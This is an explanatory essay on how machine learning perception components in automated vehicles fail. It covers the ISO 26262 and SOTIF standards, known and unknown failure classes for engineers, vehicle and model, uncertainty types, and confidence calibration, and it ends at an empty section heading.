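# Known and unknown failure modes of machine learning components in safety-critical systems

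## Background: how an automated vehicle perceives, and what counts as a failure

A machine learning component gets its behaviour from training on data. Engineers collect examples, such as photographs in which people have drawn a box around every pedestrian, and an algorithm adjusts the component's internal numbers until its outputs match the examples well enough. Learned models are now used in safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure or kill people, such as cars, industrial robots and medical scanners. Engineers know some of the ways these models fail and can test for them and design around them, but they discover others only once the system is in use. In an automated vehicle, a learned model can also miss a person whom another sensor on the same car has already measured.

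### From sensor signal to braking

Suppose a car is driving itself along a dim city street at 50 km/h when a person in a dark coat steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead. The car covers about 14 metres every second. With firm braking on dry asphalt (a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared), it needs about 14 metres to stop. That leaves 26 metres, or a little under two seconds, for everything that has to happen before the car starts braking.

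An automated vehicle's perception starts with its sensors. A camera records images many times a second, while lidar and radar measure distances. At this stage, an image is only a grid of brightness values, with nothing in it marked as a person.

A learned model, here a pedestrian detector, turns the grid into a list of objects. For each object it outputs a box, a class such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist", and a score between 0 and 1. The surrounding software then drops every entry that scores below a threshold the engineers chose. If the person in the dark coat scores 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the list that goes on to the next stage has no entry for her and looks the same as it would if the road were empty. Engineers call this a false negative, meaning that the system does not report a real object.

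The camera and its detector form one perception channel, a path from a sensor through its processing to a description of the surroundings. Many vehicles have several channels, and fusion combines their outputs into a single description. Some designs merge the raw measurements, while others merge the finished object lists. Tracking then links these descriptions over time. A track is the running record of one object's position, motion and class, which lets the system interpret two detections a tenth of a second apart as one person walking at 1.5 metres per second. Trackers commonly wait for several matching detections before they confirm a track. This keeps out spurious objects but uses up some of the two seconds.

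Prediction estimates where each tracked object will go. The estimate depends on the object's class, since a pedestrian may walk into the lane but a signpost will not. Planning picks a path and a speed that stay clear of the predicted positions. Control turns the plan into brake pressure.

Not every vehicle keeps these stages separate. An "end-to-end" network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) recommended that the main automotive safety standard not encourage such networks, because any internal structure they have emerges during training and can change arbitrarily when engineers retrain them on slightly different data, leaving a safety assessor with no stable parts to examine.

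### Camera, lidar and radar

A camera measures the light that reaches it from the scene. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera as a lens, a camera body, a colour filter, an image sensor, and a processor that turns the raw readings into a picture. The picture has high resolution, with the detail needed to tell a pedestrian from a post. A camera does not measure distance, so software has to estimate it from geometry. The camera also depends on outside light, which at night comes from headlamps and street lamps, and a dark coat reflects little of it. Glare, low sun, raindrops on the lens and fog all degrade the picture.

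Lidar emits laser pulses and times their echoes. The distance to an object is the speed of light multiplied by half the round-trip time, so an echo from a pedestrian 40 metres away arrives after about 267 nanoseconds. Some lidars measure a shift in frequency instead. By scanning the beam across the scene, the sensor builds a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of measured points. Darkness does not affect lidar because it supplies its own light, but fog, rain and snow scatter and weaken the pulses. Possenti and colleagues also list problems with highly absorptive surfaces, which return few echoes, and interference from other lidars.

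Radar transmits radio waves, in cars typically at 77 to 79 gigahertz, and estimates the range, angle and velocity of whatever reflects them. It calculates velocity from the frequency shift of the echo, which depends only on motion along the line between sensor and object. A person crossing at a right angle to that line therefore adds almost nothing to the shift. Radar is largely unaffected by darkness and works well in bad weather, but its picture is coarser than those of the other two sensors. Its typical errors come from reflections. A wave that bounces off several surfaces on its way back can produce a "ghost", an apparent object where there is none.

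### Fault, error and failure

Possenti and colleagues summarise the vocabulary of ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, which distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A *fault* is an abnormal condition that can cause a part or a system to fail. An *error* is a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the correct one. A *failure* is the end of an intended behaviour because a fault has taken effect. For example, if a lidar's laser diode loses power with age, the weakened diode is the fault, the missing echoes from 40 metres are the error, and the lidar's resulting inability to measure objects at that distance is the failure.

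A detector can miss the person in the dark coat even when every chip works, the software has no bug, the lens is clean, and the network computes exactly the function that its training produced. In this case, the function gives her a score of 0.3, and a mechanic inspecting the car would find no defect.

ISO 26262 does not cover this case, because it assumes that the intended functionality is safe and deals with hazards from electrical and electronic systems that deviate from it. A companion standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022), covers the remaining hazards. It defines a performance insufficiency as a limitation of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour when one or more triggering conditions activate it. A triggering condition is a specific circumstance in a driving scenario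 that sets off the system's hazardous reaction. For the detector, the insufficiency is its weak response to low contrast, and the triggering condition is a dark coat on a dark street. ISO gives an example of the opposite error, in which an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes unnecessarily on the motorway. A related term, insufficiency of specification, covers gaps in the requirements themselves, such as an uncommon road sign that they omit.

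*Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) distinguishes functional safety, which covers broken components inside the vehicle, from SOTIF, which covers outside conditions that the vehicle's sensors and decision-making cannot handle. The same symptom can fall under either. A lidar can lose range because of a worn diode or because of fog, but only the worn diode is a fault in the strict sense. Possenti and colleagues sort their catalogue by this distinction, though like much of the perception literature they use the word "fault" for both.

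ISO 21448 also distinguishes the component level from the vehicle level, meaning the whole driving system with all its sensors, models, fusion, planning and control. When a triggering condition activates an insufficiency in a component, the immediate result is an "output insufficiency", which may lead to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. The standard calls the component's insufficiency single-point if it leads directly to hazardous behaviour, and multiple-point if it does so only in combination with insufficiencies elsewhere. If the camera's detector misses a pedestrian but lidar detects her and the car brakes in time, the detector's error does not lead to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle.

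Under the strict wording of ISO 26262, missing a pedestrian does not count as a failure if there is no fault. The machine learning literature uses the word more broadly. Salay and colleagues reasoned that faults in a learned model, for instance in its training set, can only raise its error rate, and so lead to one general type of failure, an incorrect output for some input. A failure mode in this broader sense is a more specific pattern of incorrect outputs, such as missing pedestrians at night, whether or not there is a fault.

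The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018. Preparations for a third edition began in autumn 2023, and *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a post by the safety certification company UL, gave 2027 as the earliest release. ISO published the first full edition of ISO 21448 in June 2022, replacing a provisional text from 2019. The British Standards Institution's catalogue lists this edition, *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), as current and under review.

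### Why a trained model has no complete specification

Conventional safety engineering checks a component against its specification. Engineers write down what the component must do, refine this into more detailed requirements, and verify each level against the one above. Salay and colleagues pointed out that ISO 26262, like aerospace standards, assumes a full specification, and that a learned model breaks this assumption. The model's detailed behaviour comes from a training set, which is a finite sample of the situations it will encounter.

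The number of possible colour images of 1920 by 1080 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, is about 15 million digits long. Nearly all of these images are visual noise, but those that show a street still far outnumber the photographs in any collection. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that a specification by data will always be incomplete, and that safety then rests on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between training examples should get an output between theirs. Some learning algorithms satisfy this assumption poorly.

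The missing rules are hard to write by hand. "Identify pedestrians" is an acceptable high-level requirement, but it doesn't specify how to recognise one. Salay and colleagues asked what such a specification would be, and cited evidence that rules can capture human categories of this kind only in part, with examples needed for the rest. Partial rules still help. If no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, software can reject any detection taller than that. This rule removes some false alarms, but it can't help when the detector misses the person in the dark coat, because there is no detection to check. Testing can estimate how often a detector errs on a sample, but the estimate is statistical and the sample may contain few of the rare cases that matter most for safety.

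How much of this is specific to machine learning is debatable. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the difficulty comes from the open world in which the car drives. Developers cannot foresee every situation, and a system made entirely of hand-written rules would have the same gap. The paper considers other problems specific to learned models, namely the opacity of the network, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and questions about whether a dataset covers what it should. This distinction seems right.

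The problem also occurs outside driving. The National Academies' committee describes medical imaging systems that are trained on data from patients at a university hospital and then used at a hospital with a very different patient population, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. Conditions that were rare in the training data become common, and the error rate rises.

### The operational design domain and the four scenario areas

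No driving system can handle everything, so engineers specify each system for a limited set of conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). These conditions include types of road, times of day, weather, and the car's own state, such as its speed and what its sensors can perceive. Automated driving has a limited ODD up to Level 4, at which the car drives without expecting a human to take over, while Level 5, full automation, has none of these limits.

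An operational design domain (ODD) narrows the conditions a car must handle but leaves two problems. First, the car has to detect whether it is still inside its ODD, and as the National Academies' committee notes, a fog detector built on a learned model will also make mistakes. Second, the domain is an open world, so even a car that stays on dry city streets, as its ODD requires, will sooner or later meet a vehicle or object absent from its training data.

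Within the ODD, ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether they are known. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) gives the usual numbering of the four resulting categories. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Area | Scenarios | Pedestrian at night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Light coat under a street lamp; in tests the car brakes in time |
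| 2 | Known, hazardous | Dark coat, no lamp; in tests the car brakes too late |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | A person behind a sheet of plasterboard; nobody has tried it, and the car would not brake |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | A person in a carnival costume; nobody has tried it, and the car would brake |

As Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) summarise the standard in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, engineers evaluate the risk in area 2 and reduce it by changing the function. For area 3, they need a testing strategy and a statistical argument that the remaining risk is acceptably low. The size of an area is the number of scenarios in it and doesn't measure their risk, which depends on how often each one occurs and how much harm follows. For example, if a car meets a familiar scenario every 10,000 kilometres and mishandles it one time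 in a hundred, that scenario produces one hazardous event per million kilometres. A thousand unfamiliar scenarios produce hazardous events at the same rate if each occurs once in a billion kilometres and the car mishandles it every time.

Scenarios move between areas as work proceeds. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a method that flags an area 3 scenario when a simulated layout makes the navigation software violate its safety boundaries. Engineers then treat the scenario as area 2 and develop a countermeasure that moves it to area 1. How much of this can be done before deployment is contested. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects that ISO 21448 presumes engineers can write complete enough specifications before deployment. But the standard also requires a plan for monitoring vehicles in the field, which would make little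 sense if no area 3 scenarios remained at release.

The first step on that route, from area 3 to area 2, does not change the car. The detector still misses the person behind the plasterboard, and the only difference is that some engineers have now seen it happen. So "known" must mean known to somebody, but the definitions do not state who. ISO notes that an insufficiency can be known or unknown "at a given point in the system lifecycle", which specifies when but not to whom. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) refers to the prior knowledge that "one may have". Madala and Do (2021), in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, read the standards as taking the engineers' point of view, and object that what is unknown to the engineers can differ from what is unknown to the vehicle or to a learned model inside it. It is unclear whose knowledge should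 count when, as on the dim street, the radar receives an echo from the person in the dark coat but the camera's list has no entry for her.

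## Known to whom: the engineers, the vehicle and the learned model

Madala and Do propose recording separately what is known to the engineers, the vehicle and the learned model. On the dim street, whether the car brakes depends on what the detector and the radar have registered, and a safety analysis that covers only the engineers' knowledge leaves this out.

Saying that a car or a neural network "knows" something is a figure of speech. Madala and Do apply their scheme to any "intelligent agent", which can be a person, a group, an organisation or an autonomous system. In their examples, a machine counts as knowing what it measures or outputs correctly.

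### Knowledge as sets

The scheme starts from a set U, which contains everything there is to know. For any one agent, U divides into K, the knowledge the agent has, and N, the rest:

U = K ∪ N

K divides again into direct knowledge, D, which the agent grasps easily on seeing an object, action or event, and indirect knowledge, I, which it can infer from D:

K = D ∪ I

Madala and Do define I in full as

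I = { f(x) | x ∈ P(D) and g(f(x)) ∈ V }

where P(D) is the collection of all subsets of D, f(x) is the inference that a subset x supports, and g checks that inference and returns one of the two members of V, "valid" or "invalid".

Suppose an engineer knows that the detector misses dark coats at night, and that the car's software ignores the lidar whenever the camera disagrees with it. These facts imply that the car will drive towards a person in a dark coat at night even when its lidar has measured that person. The conclusion belongs to I, and so to the engineer's knowledge, but she may never have put the two facts together, since even twenty facts have more than a million subsets and nobody works through them all.

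K and N settle only whether the agent has the knowledge. The classification also depends on whether the agent identifies the item when it matters, and this gives four classes:

- **Known known:** the agent has the knowledge and recognises the item, as when it identifies an object correctly.
- **Known unknown:** the agent lacks the knowledge but recognises the gap. Madala and Do's example is a runtime monitor, a program that checks a learned model during operation and flags that the model is uncertain about its input.
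- **Unknown known:** the agent has the knowledge but fails to recognise or use it. The causes include incomplete analysis, unexamined assumptions and, in people, stress.
- **Unknown unknown:** the agent lacks the knowledge and doesn't recognise that anything is missing.

Once somebody exposes an unknown known, it becomes a known known, since the knowledge was already there. An unknown unknown usually becomes a known unknown when exposed, because seeing a failure does not explain it. It becomes a known known only if the agent has enough expertise or gets help from others who have it.

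The line between K and N is less sharp than in the formula. To recognise a gap, an agent must already know a little about what is missing. Madala and Do therefore place a few elements of a known unknown in D, although their grid puts known unknowns entirely outside the agent's knowledge.

### What each observer can miss

For a learned model, an unknown is anything it cannot identify or detect. Madala and Do call the unknown an "unknown known" when the model's output is wrong for the current input but right for earlier or later ones. For example, a detector finds a pedestrian in one camera frame and misses her in the next. On their account, the model has the knowledge to identify her but does not always infer correctly from it. An "unknown unknown" is something the model was not trained on. If the training images include nobody of a certain race or in a certain type of clothing, the model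 may fail to detect such people.

Something unknown to one model may be known to the vehicle as a whole. For example, a traffic-sign detector is not trained on pedestrians, but the same car can carry another model that is.

At the vehicle level, the classification depends on the architecture and on how sensor fusion resolves disagreements. Madala and Do's running example is a Level 5 car with cameras and a lidar in a city crowded with pedestrians. The camera's model misses a pedestrian and the lidar detects him, but the software gives the cameras priority, so the motion planner acts as if nobody were there. This is an unknown known for the vehicle because it had the correct information but did not use it.

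If developers don't train a vehicle for snow because snow is rare in the region, it is an unknown unknown for the vehicle when it falls. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that the vehicle itself is responsible by default for staying inside its operational design domain, so a "no snow" limit in the specification helps only if the vehicle recognises snow. This is a reason to treat the vehicle as an observer in its own right.

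Engineers have unknown knowns when they overlook something they already know. In Madala and Do's example, a team knows that pedestrians differ in race but assumes without checking that the detector works equally well for everyone. In UL Solutions' interview *SOTIF Analysis of Machine Learning Models in Autonomous vehicles*, Madala, by then a functional safety engineer at kVA by UL, gave an example from practice. Engineers tend to assume that pedestrians never cross a highway, although about 18 per cent of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen on freeways and highways. He also explained that an overall accuracy figure can hide such a gap. If a test includes 95 people in light coats and five in dark ones, a detector that finds everyone in a light coat and nobody in a dark one still scores 95 per cent.

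As an example of an unknown unknown, Madala and Do imagine a car that hits a pedestrian in a reflective costume of a kind the engineers had never seen and so did not design for. Another example is the cause of the detector's frame-to-frame loss. Until engineers observe the loss, they don't know it happens, let alone why.

### The same failure in three classes

The table classifies six failures for each observer. Asterisks mark Madala and Do's own classifications. The other entries apply their definitions and would change if the stated details changed.

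| Failure | Engineers | Vehicle | Camera's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector finds a pedestrian in one frame and loses her in the next | Unknown unknown*: they have never seen it do this | Known known: the tracker keeps her track | Unknown known*: it was right one frame earlier |
| The detector misses a person in unfamiliar clothing; the lidar detects him, but cameras take priority | Unknown known: they wrote the priority rule but never worked out this consequence | Unknown known*: it ignores a correct detection | Unknown unknown: the training data has no such clothing |
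| Snow falls where it is rare | Known unknown: they excluded snow and have not tested the car in it | Unknown unknown*: nothing on board recognises snow | Unknown unknown: the training data has no snow |
| The car hits a pedestrian in a reflective costume | Unknown unknown*: they have never seen such a costume | Unknown unknown: no channel reports a person | Unknown unknown: the training data has no such costume |
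| The detector misses people of a race absent from its training data | Unknown known*: they assumed equal performance | Known known: the lidar detects them and the car brakes | Unknown unknown*: it had no training on them |
| The detector misses dark coats on unlit streets, and the engineers have documented this | Known known: their test report describes it | Unknown unknown: nothing on board reports the person or the limitation | Unknown known: it finds the same person under the next street lamp |

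In the last row, the engineers know what they need to, but their report does not change what the car does. They could restrict the car to lit streets, or add a light sensor so that the car can recognise when its detector is unreliable. The sensor would make the limitation a known unknown for the vehicle, which could then slow down even though it still could not detect the person. Madala and Do do not cover such cases. They give examples only of unknown knowns and unknown unknowns for each observer.

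The entry for snow departs from their wording. They count something as an unknown known when engineers leave it out on purpose, for instance to reduce complexity. This contradicts their definition, since engineers who deliberately exclude snow have recognised it.

### Aleatory, epistemic and ontological uncertainty

*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2020) classifies uncertainty by how well a model matches the thing it represents. Models here include equations, diagrams, neural networks and the mental pictures of individual engineers. Gansch and Adee, who work at Bosch, describe the development of an automated car as a control loop in which the developer studies traffic, models it, builds a car from those models, and then learns from prototypes and from cars in the field. They cite Conant and Ashby's theorem from cybernetics that every good regulator of a system must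 be a model of that system. On this view, uncertainty comes from models that are inaccurate or wrong.

Their example is a universe that contains only two planets, both so uniform that an astronomer can treat them as points. She can model them with Newton's laws, using their starting positions and velocities to calculate where each will be at any later time. Alternatively, she can record their positions repeatedly and calculate the probability of finding a planet in a given region.

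*Aleatory* uncertainty is the randomness that remains under a given probabilistic model, however much data the astronomer collects. She can't work out a planet's current position from her table of probabilities, but she can calculate it from Newton's equations. The planet's position therefore has aleatory uncertainty under the first model and none under the second.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) instead defines aleatory uncertainty as variability inherent in the world, which more knowledge or data cannot reduce, and gives the unpredictable appearance of a pedestrian in the lane as an example. By Gansch and Adee's definition, this uncertainty is irreducible only as long as the model stays the same. A model that contains only the average number of pedestrians per kilometre can't predict when one will appear, but a model that also includes a bus that has just stopped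 ahead can predict this better. Gansch and Adee's definition is more useful to engineers because they can change the model.

*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from limited data or an inexact model, and learning more reduces it. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) gives the example of a car whose mass is somewhere between 950 and 1,050 kilograms, an uncertainty that weighing the car would resolve. In the planetary example, suppose that the planets are lumpy instead of uniform. Newton's laws still hold, but calculations that treat the planets as points now give slightly wrong orbits. The astronomer can correct them if she can find out how the mass is distributed. Her table of probabilities is also inexact, because it comes from a finite number of observations. If a planet spends a quarter of its time in some region, 100 independent observations give an estimate of that share with a standard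 error of about 4 percentage points, and 10,000 reduce the error to about 0.4. More observations improve her estimates of the probabilities but don't make the planet's position at a given moment any less random.

*Ontological* uncertainty is the possibility that something relevant is missing from the model. Suppose a third planet's pull disturbs the other two. Neither of the astronomer's models includes this planet, and measuring the first two planets' masses more precisely will not add it. She needs a new model with three bodies. As a rule of thumb, Gansch and Adee associate epistemic uncertainty with a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty with its correctness, and they take surprise at new behaviour as the sign of ontological uncertainty. They admit that the boundary is blurred. An astronomer who sees a small deviation from the predicted orbit can't tell at once whether the planets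 are lumpy or a third one is pulling at them.

### Four means and a worked example

Gansch and Adee adapt four means of dealing with uncertainty from Laprie's taxonomy of dependable computing, which applied them to faults:

- **Prevention** avoids uncertainty, for instance through a simpler architecture or a narrower operational design domain.
- **Removal** reduces it through safety analysis during development and observation of cars in the field.
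- **Tolerance** lets the car operate safely despite it, with overlapping sensors or learned models that output their own uncertainty.
- **Forecasting** estimates how much uncertainty remains, which a company needs to know before it releases a car.

They put prevention first because it makes further measures unnecessary, but they expect an open world to require tolerance as well as prevention and removal. They prefer field observation for ontological uncertainty and consider tolerance weak against it, because developers can build only what they know into the car. This view of tolerance may be too pessimistic. A car that uses lidar to brake for any solid obstacle in its lane will also brake for obstacles that nobody has imagined.

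Gansch and Adee illustrate removal with a camera whose learned model classifies objects as cars or pedestrians. They assume that 60 per cent of the objects it meets are cars, 30 per cent are pedestrians and 10 per cent are something else. These shares represent aleatory uncertainty. When the object is a pedestrian, the classifier outputs "pedestrian" with probability 0.9, "car" with probability 0.005 and nothing with probability 0.045. Gansch and Adee assign the remaining 0.05 to "car or pedestrian", which the classifier never outputs, because the developers do not know how to divide it between the two classes. The probability of a correct answer therefore lies between 0.9 and 0.95. This uncertainty is epistemic, and further testing would narrow the interval.

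The "something else" category represents ontological uncertainty. For such an object, the classifier outputs nothing with probability 0.7. The overall probability that it outputs nothing is then

0.6 × 0.045 + 0.3 × 0.045 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.1105

of which 0.07 comes from objects outside the two classes. Such objects are a tenth of the total but account for about 63 per cent of the cases in which the classifier outputs nothing. (The printed probabilities for them add up to 0.9. If the missing tenth also belonged under "nothing", the share would be about 66 per cent.) More images of cars and pedestrians would do little for these cases. The developers need to find out what the other objects are and extend the model.

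The calculation depends on the assumed 10 per cent, and it's hard to see how anyone could measure the frequency of objects that nobody has thought of. The developers have also recognised a gap by adding a category for unknown objects. In Madala and Do's terms, this turns an unknown unknown into a known unknown, although the developers still can't name any object in that category.

### Where the two schemes match

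Gansch and Adee equate epistemic uncertainty with known unknowns and ontological uncertainty with unknown unknowns. The schemes agree on these two classes as long as the observer is the developing company, whose models Gansch and Adee describe. With several observers, each needs its own classification. For example, the engineers who excluded snow have epistemic uncertainty about how the car will behave in it, while the car's software has no representation of snow.

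Aleatory uncertainty does not correspond to any of the four classes. Engineers might know precisely how often pedestrians step out without looking, which is a known known, and still be unable to predict whether the next one will.

Unknown knowns have no counterpart in Gansch and Adee's taxonomy. Their closest concept is tacit knowledge, which individual developers have but cannot write down. The ignored lidar detection does not fit any of their three types, because the measurement is accurate and the pedestrian is in the car's data. A different fusion rule might help, but more data or a richer model of the world would not. Madala and Do's main contribution is to name this kind of failure at the vehicle level.

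Epistemic uncertainty also corresponds less closely to known unknowns than it seems to. Gansch and Adee define it as a lack of knowledge that we are aware of, but in machine learning the term usually doesn't require awareness. *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (2020) uses "epistemic" for uncertainty in a model's parameters, which arises when the dataset is too small or represents the operational design domain poorly. A detector trained on few examples of dark coats has this uncertainty whether or not its output reveals it. The paper uses "unknown-unknowns" for predictions that are highly confident and wrong. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), Bickford-Smith, Kossen and colleagues go further and argue that existing discussions of the aleatory–epistemic division are incoherent because researchers have too few terms for the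 distinct quantities they want to describe.

The known–unknown vocabulary is also unsettled. If engineers have documented a set of test images in which the detector misses people in dark coats, Madala and Do would call this failure a known known to the engineers. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), which builds on Gansch and Adee, would call it a known unknown, because it uses that term for triggering conditions that engineers know can lead to hazardous behaviour. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) defines the terms by similarity to labelled data. A known unknown is an unlabelled example close enough to a labelled one for software to derive its label automatically, and every other unlabelled example is an unknown unknown. By this definition, a mirror image of a labelled pedestrian would be a known unknown even if the detector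 handles it correctly.

*Knowns and Unknowns* (2023), a requirements engineering study of maritime surveyors, uses "unknown known" differently, for relevant knowledge that users have and developers lack, whether or not the users realise they have it. By analogy, if the lidar has measured a pedestrian but the camera has missed her, she would be an unknown known for the camera's detector. In Madala and Do's usage, she is an unknown known for the vehicle, which has the measurement but fails to use it. Anyone comparing safety documents from different companies has to check which meaning each document uses.

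### Does a correct output show knowledge?

Madala and Do infer from a correct output that the model has knowledge. When a detector finds a pedestrian in one frame and loses her in the next, they conclude that it knows how to identify her and failed to do so. But it may have found her for the wrong reason. If most pedestrians in the training images stand on zebra crossings, the detector may respond partly to the stripes, so that it finds her on the crossing and loses her when she steps off. In that case it never knew how to identify her, and the failure is closer to an unknown unknown. The same reasoning would also attribute knowledge to a detector that reported a pedestrian in every frame, because its output would be correct whenever one was present.

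The set notation does not solve this problem. Because I allows inferences that g marks as invalid, a false conclusion counts as an agent's knowledge. If a detector classifies a pedestrian as a signpost, that classification could count as indirect knowledge. The examples work because Madala and Do use "know" in its ordinary sense, which requires being right.

Their comparison of the observers also contradicts itself. They argue that an element of the operational design domain that engineers do not know about remains an unknown unknown for the vehicle and the model, because nobody will have designed for it. In the same passage, they note that learned models can generalise, giving the right output for inputs unlike any in their training. A detector might find a person in a carnival costume that no engineer considered. If a correct output counts as knowledge, that person is a known known for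 the detector but an unknown unknown for the engineers. The sounder claim is that engineers have no evidence about how the model will handle something they have never thought of, because they haven't tested it.

Madala and Do attribute the difference between observers to learned models being "stochastic" and not very robust. They argue that with robust, non-random algorithms, the vehicle's unknowns would coincide with the engineers'. Madala's interview with UL Solutions weakens the argument about randomness, because he explained there that engineers can make a learned model computationally deterministic, so that the same image always produces the same output, even if the output is wrong. A deterministic detector can still detect a pedestrian in one frame and miss them in the next, because consecutive frames are different images. Robust algorithms alone would not make the observers' knowledge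 coincide either, because a hand-written program has no access to its engineers' test report unless they build the relevant limits into it.

The framework also lacks empirical support. Madala and Do acknowledge that they used one small running example, considered only Level 5 vehicles, and left out communication between vehicles and their surroundings. They report no comparison between a team that analysed all three observers and one that considered only the engineers, so it is not known whether the extra work finds more hazards. Their conclusion that the observers' unknowns can differ doesn't need such a comparison, because one clear case is enough to establish it.

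### Related work and the vehicle's own view

Independent work that tests or disputes the three-observer scheme is hard to find. Madala himself kept the distinction in the interview, where he described the goal as reducing what the vehicle doesn't know and stressed that an engineer's knowledge does not automatically become the vehicle's. *Metrics for Machine Learning Models to Facilitate SOTIF Analysis in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Madala and Avalos Gonzalez, proposes scenario-based measures that focus on whether a model's incorrect output results in a crash or near crash. These measures connect the model's errors to the vehicle's behaviour, but they do not require anyone to sort the errors into the four classes.

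Other researchers make similar distinctions. *Evolve the Model Universe of a System Universe* (2023) separates objective uncertainty, which exists independently of any observer, from subjective uncertainty, which depends on what a "belief agent" has observed and inferred. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, locate uncertainty in the environment, in the sensors, and in the functions that perceive and decide. Their division by source has a similar practical implication, because engineers can discover a new kind of obstacle without improving the sensor or the detector.

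Researchers disagree about how far a vehicle can recognise its own unknown unknowns. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* argues that a system cannot manage ontological uncertainty from within, and that only an external observer with other knowledge can resolve it. The paper's example is "pedestrian", a concept at a different level from the pixel values of an image. *Towards Continuous Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes runtime monitoring so that a system can itself identify when it is exposed to a previously unknown hazardous condition, react immediately, and start a redesign.

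Both positions can be right if recognising a gap is different from filling it. A monitor might detect that the camera image looks unlike anything in the training data without identifying the cause as snow. The car could then slow down, and engineers could later work out the cause from the recording. The detection would turn an unknown unknown into a known unknown for the vehicle while it was still driving, but only if the unfamiliar condition left a trace the monitor could measure. On the dim street, the detector did produce such a trace, the score of 0.3 that the threshold removed.

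## How a single model fails without signalling it

The score of 0.3 does not necessarily mean a 30 per cent chance that the object is a pedestrian. A detector can give a high score to a wrong answer. When it misses an object, it often outputs nothing, so the rest of the car receives no sign of the error.

### Confidence scores and calibration

The last layer of a typical classification network computes an unbounded number for each class, called a logit. A fixed formula, softmax, turns the logits z into positive scores p that add up to 1:

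p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.88 when its logit is 2 and the logit for "background" is 0. If the "pedestrian" logit rises to 4, the score rises to 0.98. Softmax only rescales the logits and does not measure how often the network is right. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) calls it a mere normalisation technique that often yields overconfident predictions. Training contributes to the overconfidence because the usual objective keeps widening the gaps between logits even after the network classifies every training example correctly.

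A model is *calibrated* if its scores match the frequency with which it is right:

P(correct | score = s) = s, for every score s

If a calibrated detector outputs 1,000 boxes with a score of 0.9, about 900 of them are correct. Engineers can check this on labelled images and adjust the scores afterwards. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) lists one such adjustment, temperature scaling, among the practical techniques for road vehicles. Temperature scaling divides all logits by a constant. For example, dividing logits of 4 and 0 by 2 lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.88. With two classes, the ranking of the boxes stays the same, so the detector is no better at telling a pedestrian from a shadow.

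Calibration is also an average over a set of images. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 boxes come from daytime images, where 95 per cent are correct, and 100 come from night images, where 45 per cent are correct. Then 855 + 45 = 900 boxes are correct, so the detector is calibrated at 0.9 even though 55 of the 100 night boxes are wrong.

### Disagreement between networks

Engineers can estimate uncertainty by training several networks on the same task, called an ensemble, and measuring the spread of their outputs. Monte Carlo dropout requires training only one network. It runs that network many times, switches off a random part of it on each run, and measures the spread of those outputs.

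The usual calculation uses entropy, which measures in bits how undecided a probability is. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a box contains a pedestrian, the entropy of a probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit at p = 0.5, as for a fair coin, and 0 when p is 0 or 1. For M networks with outputs p₁ to p_M and average p̄, the total splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I

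The first part, the expected entropy, is the average uncertainty of the individual networks' predictions. The remainder, the mutual information I, measures how much the networks disagree, and it is zero when they all give the same output.

| Outputs for "pedestrian" | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
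| 0.99 and 0.99, both wrong | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

The first two rows have the same total, and only the split distinguishes the row where both networks are undecided from the row where they contradict each other. In the last row, both networks are confident and wrong, and every quantity is close to zero. Two networks that were confident and right would produce the same numbers, because the formula does not include the true answer.

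This kind of failure is plausible because the members of an ensemble usually learn from the same images. If none of those images shows a person in a reflective costume, all the networks may classify the costume as a road sign. Researchers often interpret the expected entropy as aleatory uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. Under this interpretation, the ensemble's measured epistemic uncertainty about the costume would be zero, even though missing training data caused the error.

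Computing time also limits these methods. Mohseni and colleagues cite an implementation of Monte Carlo dropout that had to run PilotNet, a network that steers a car from camera images, 128 times for each estimate. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that provably accurate uncertainty estimates take too long to compute in a moving vehicle, and that the faster approximations are either still too slow or not reliable enough for safety-critical use.

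### Missed objects and lost detections

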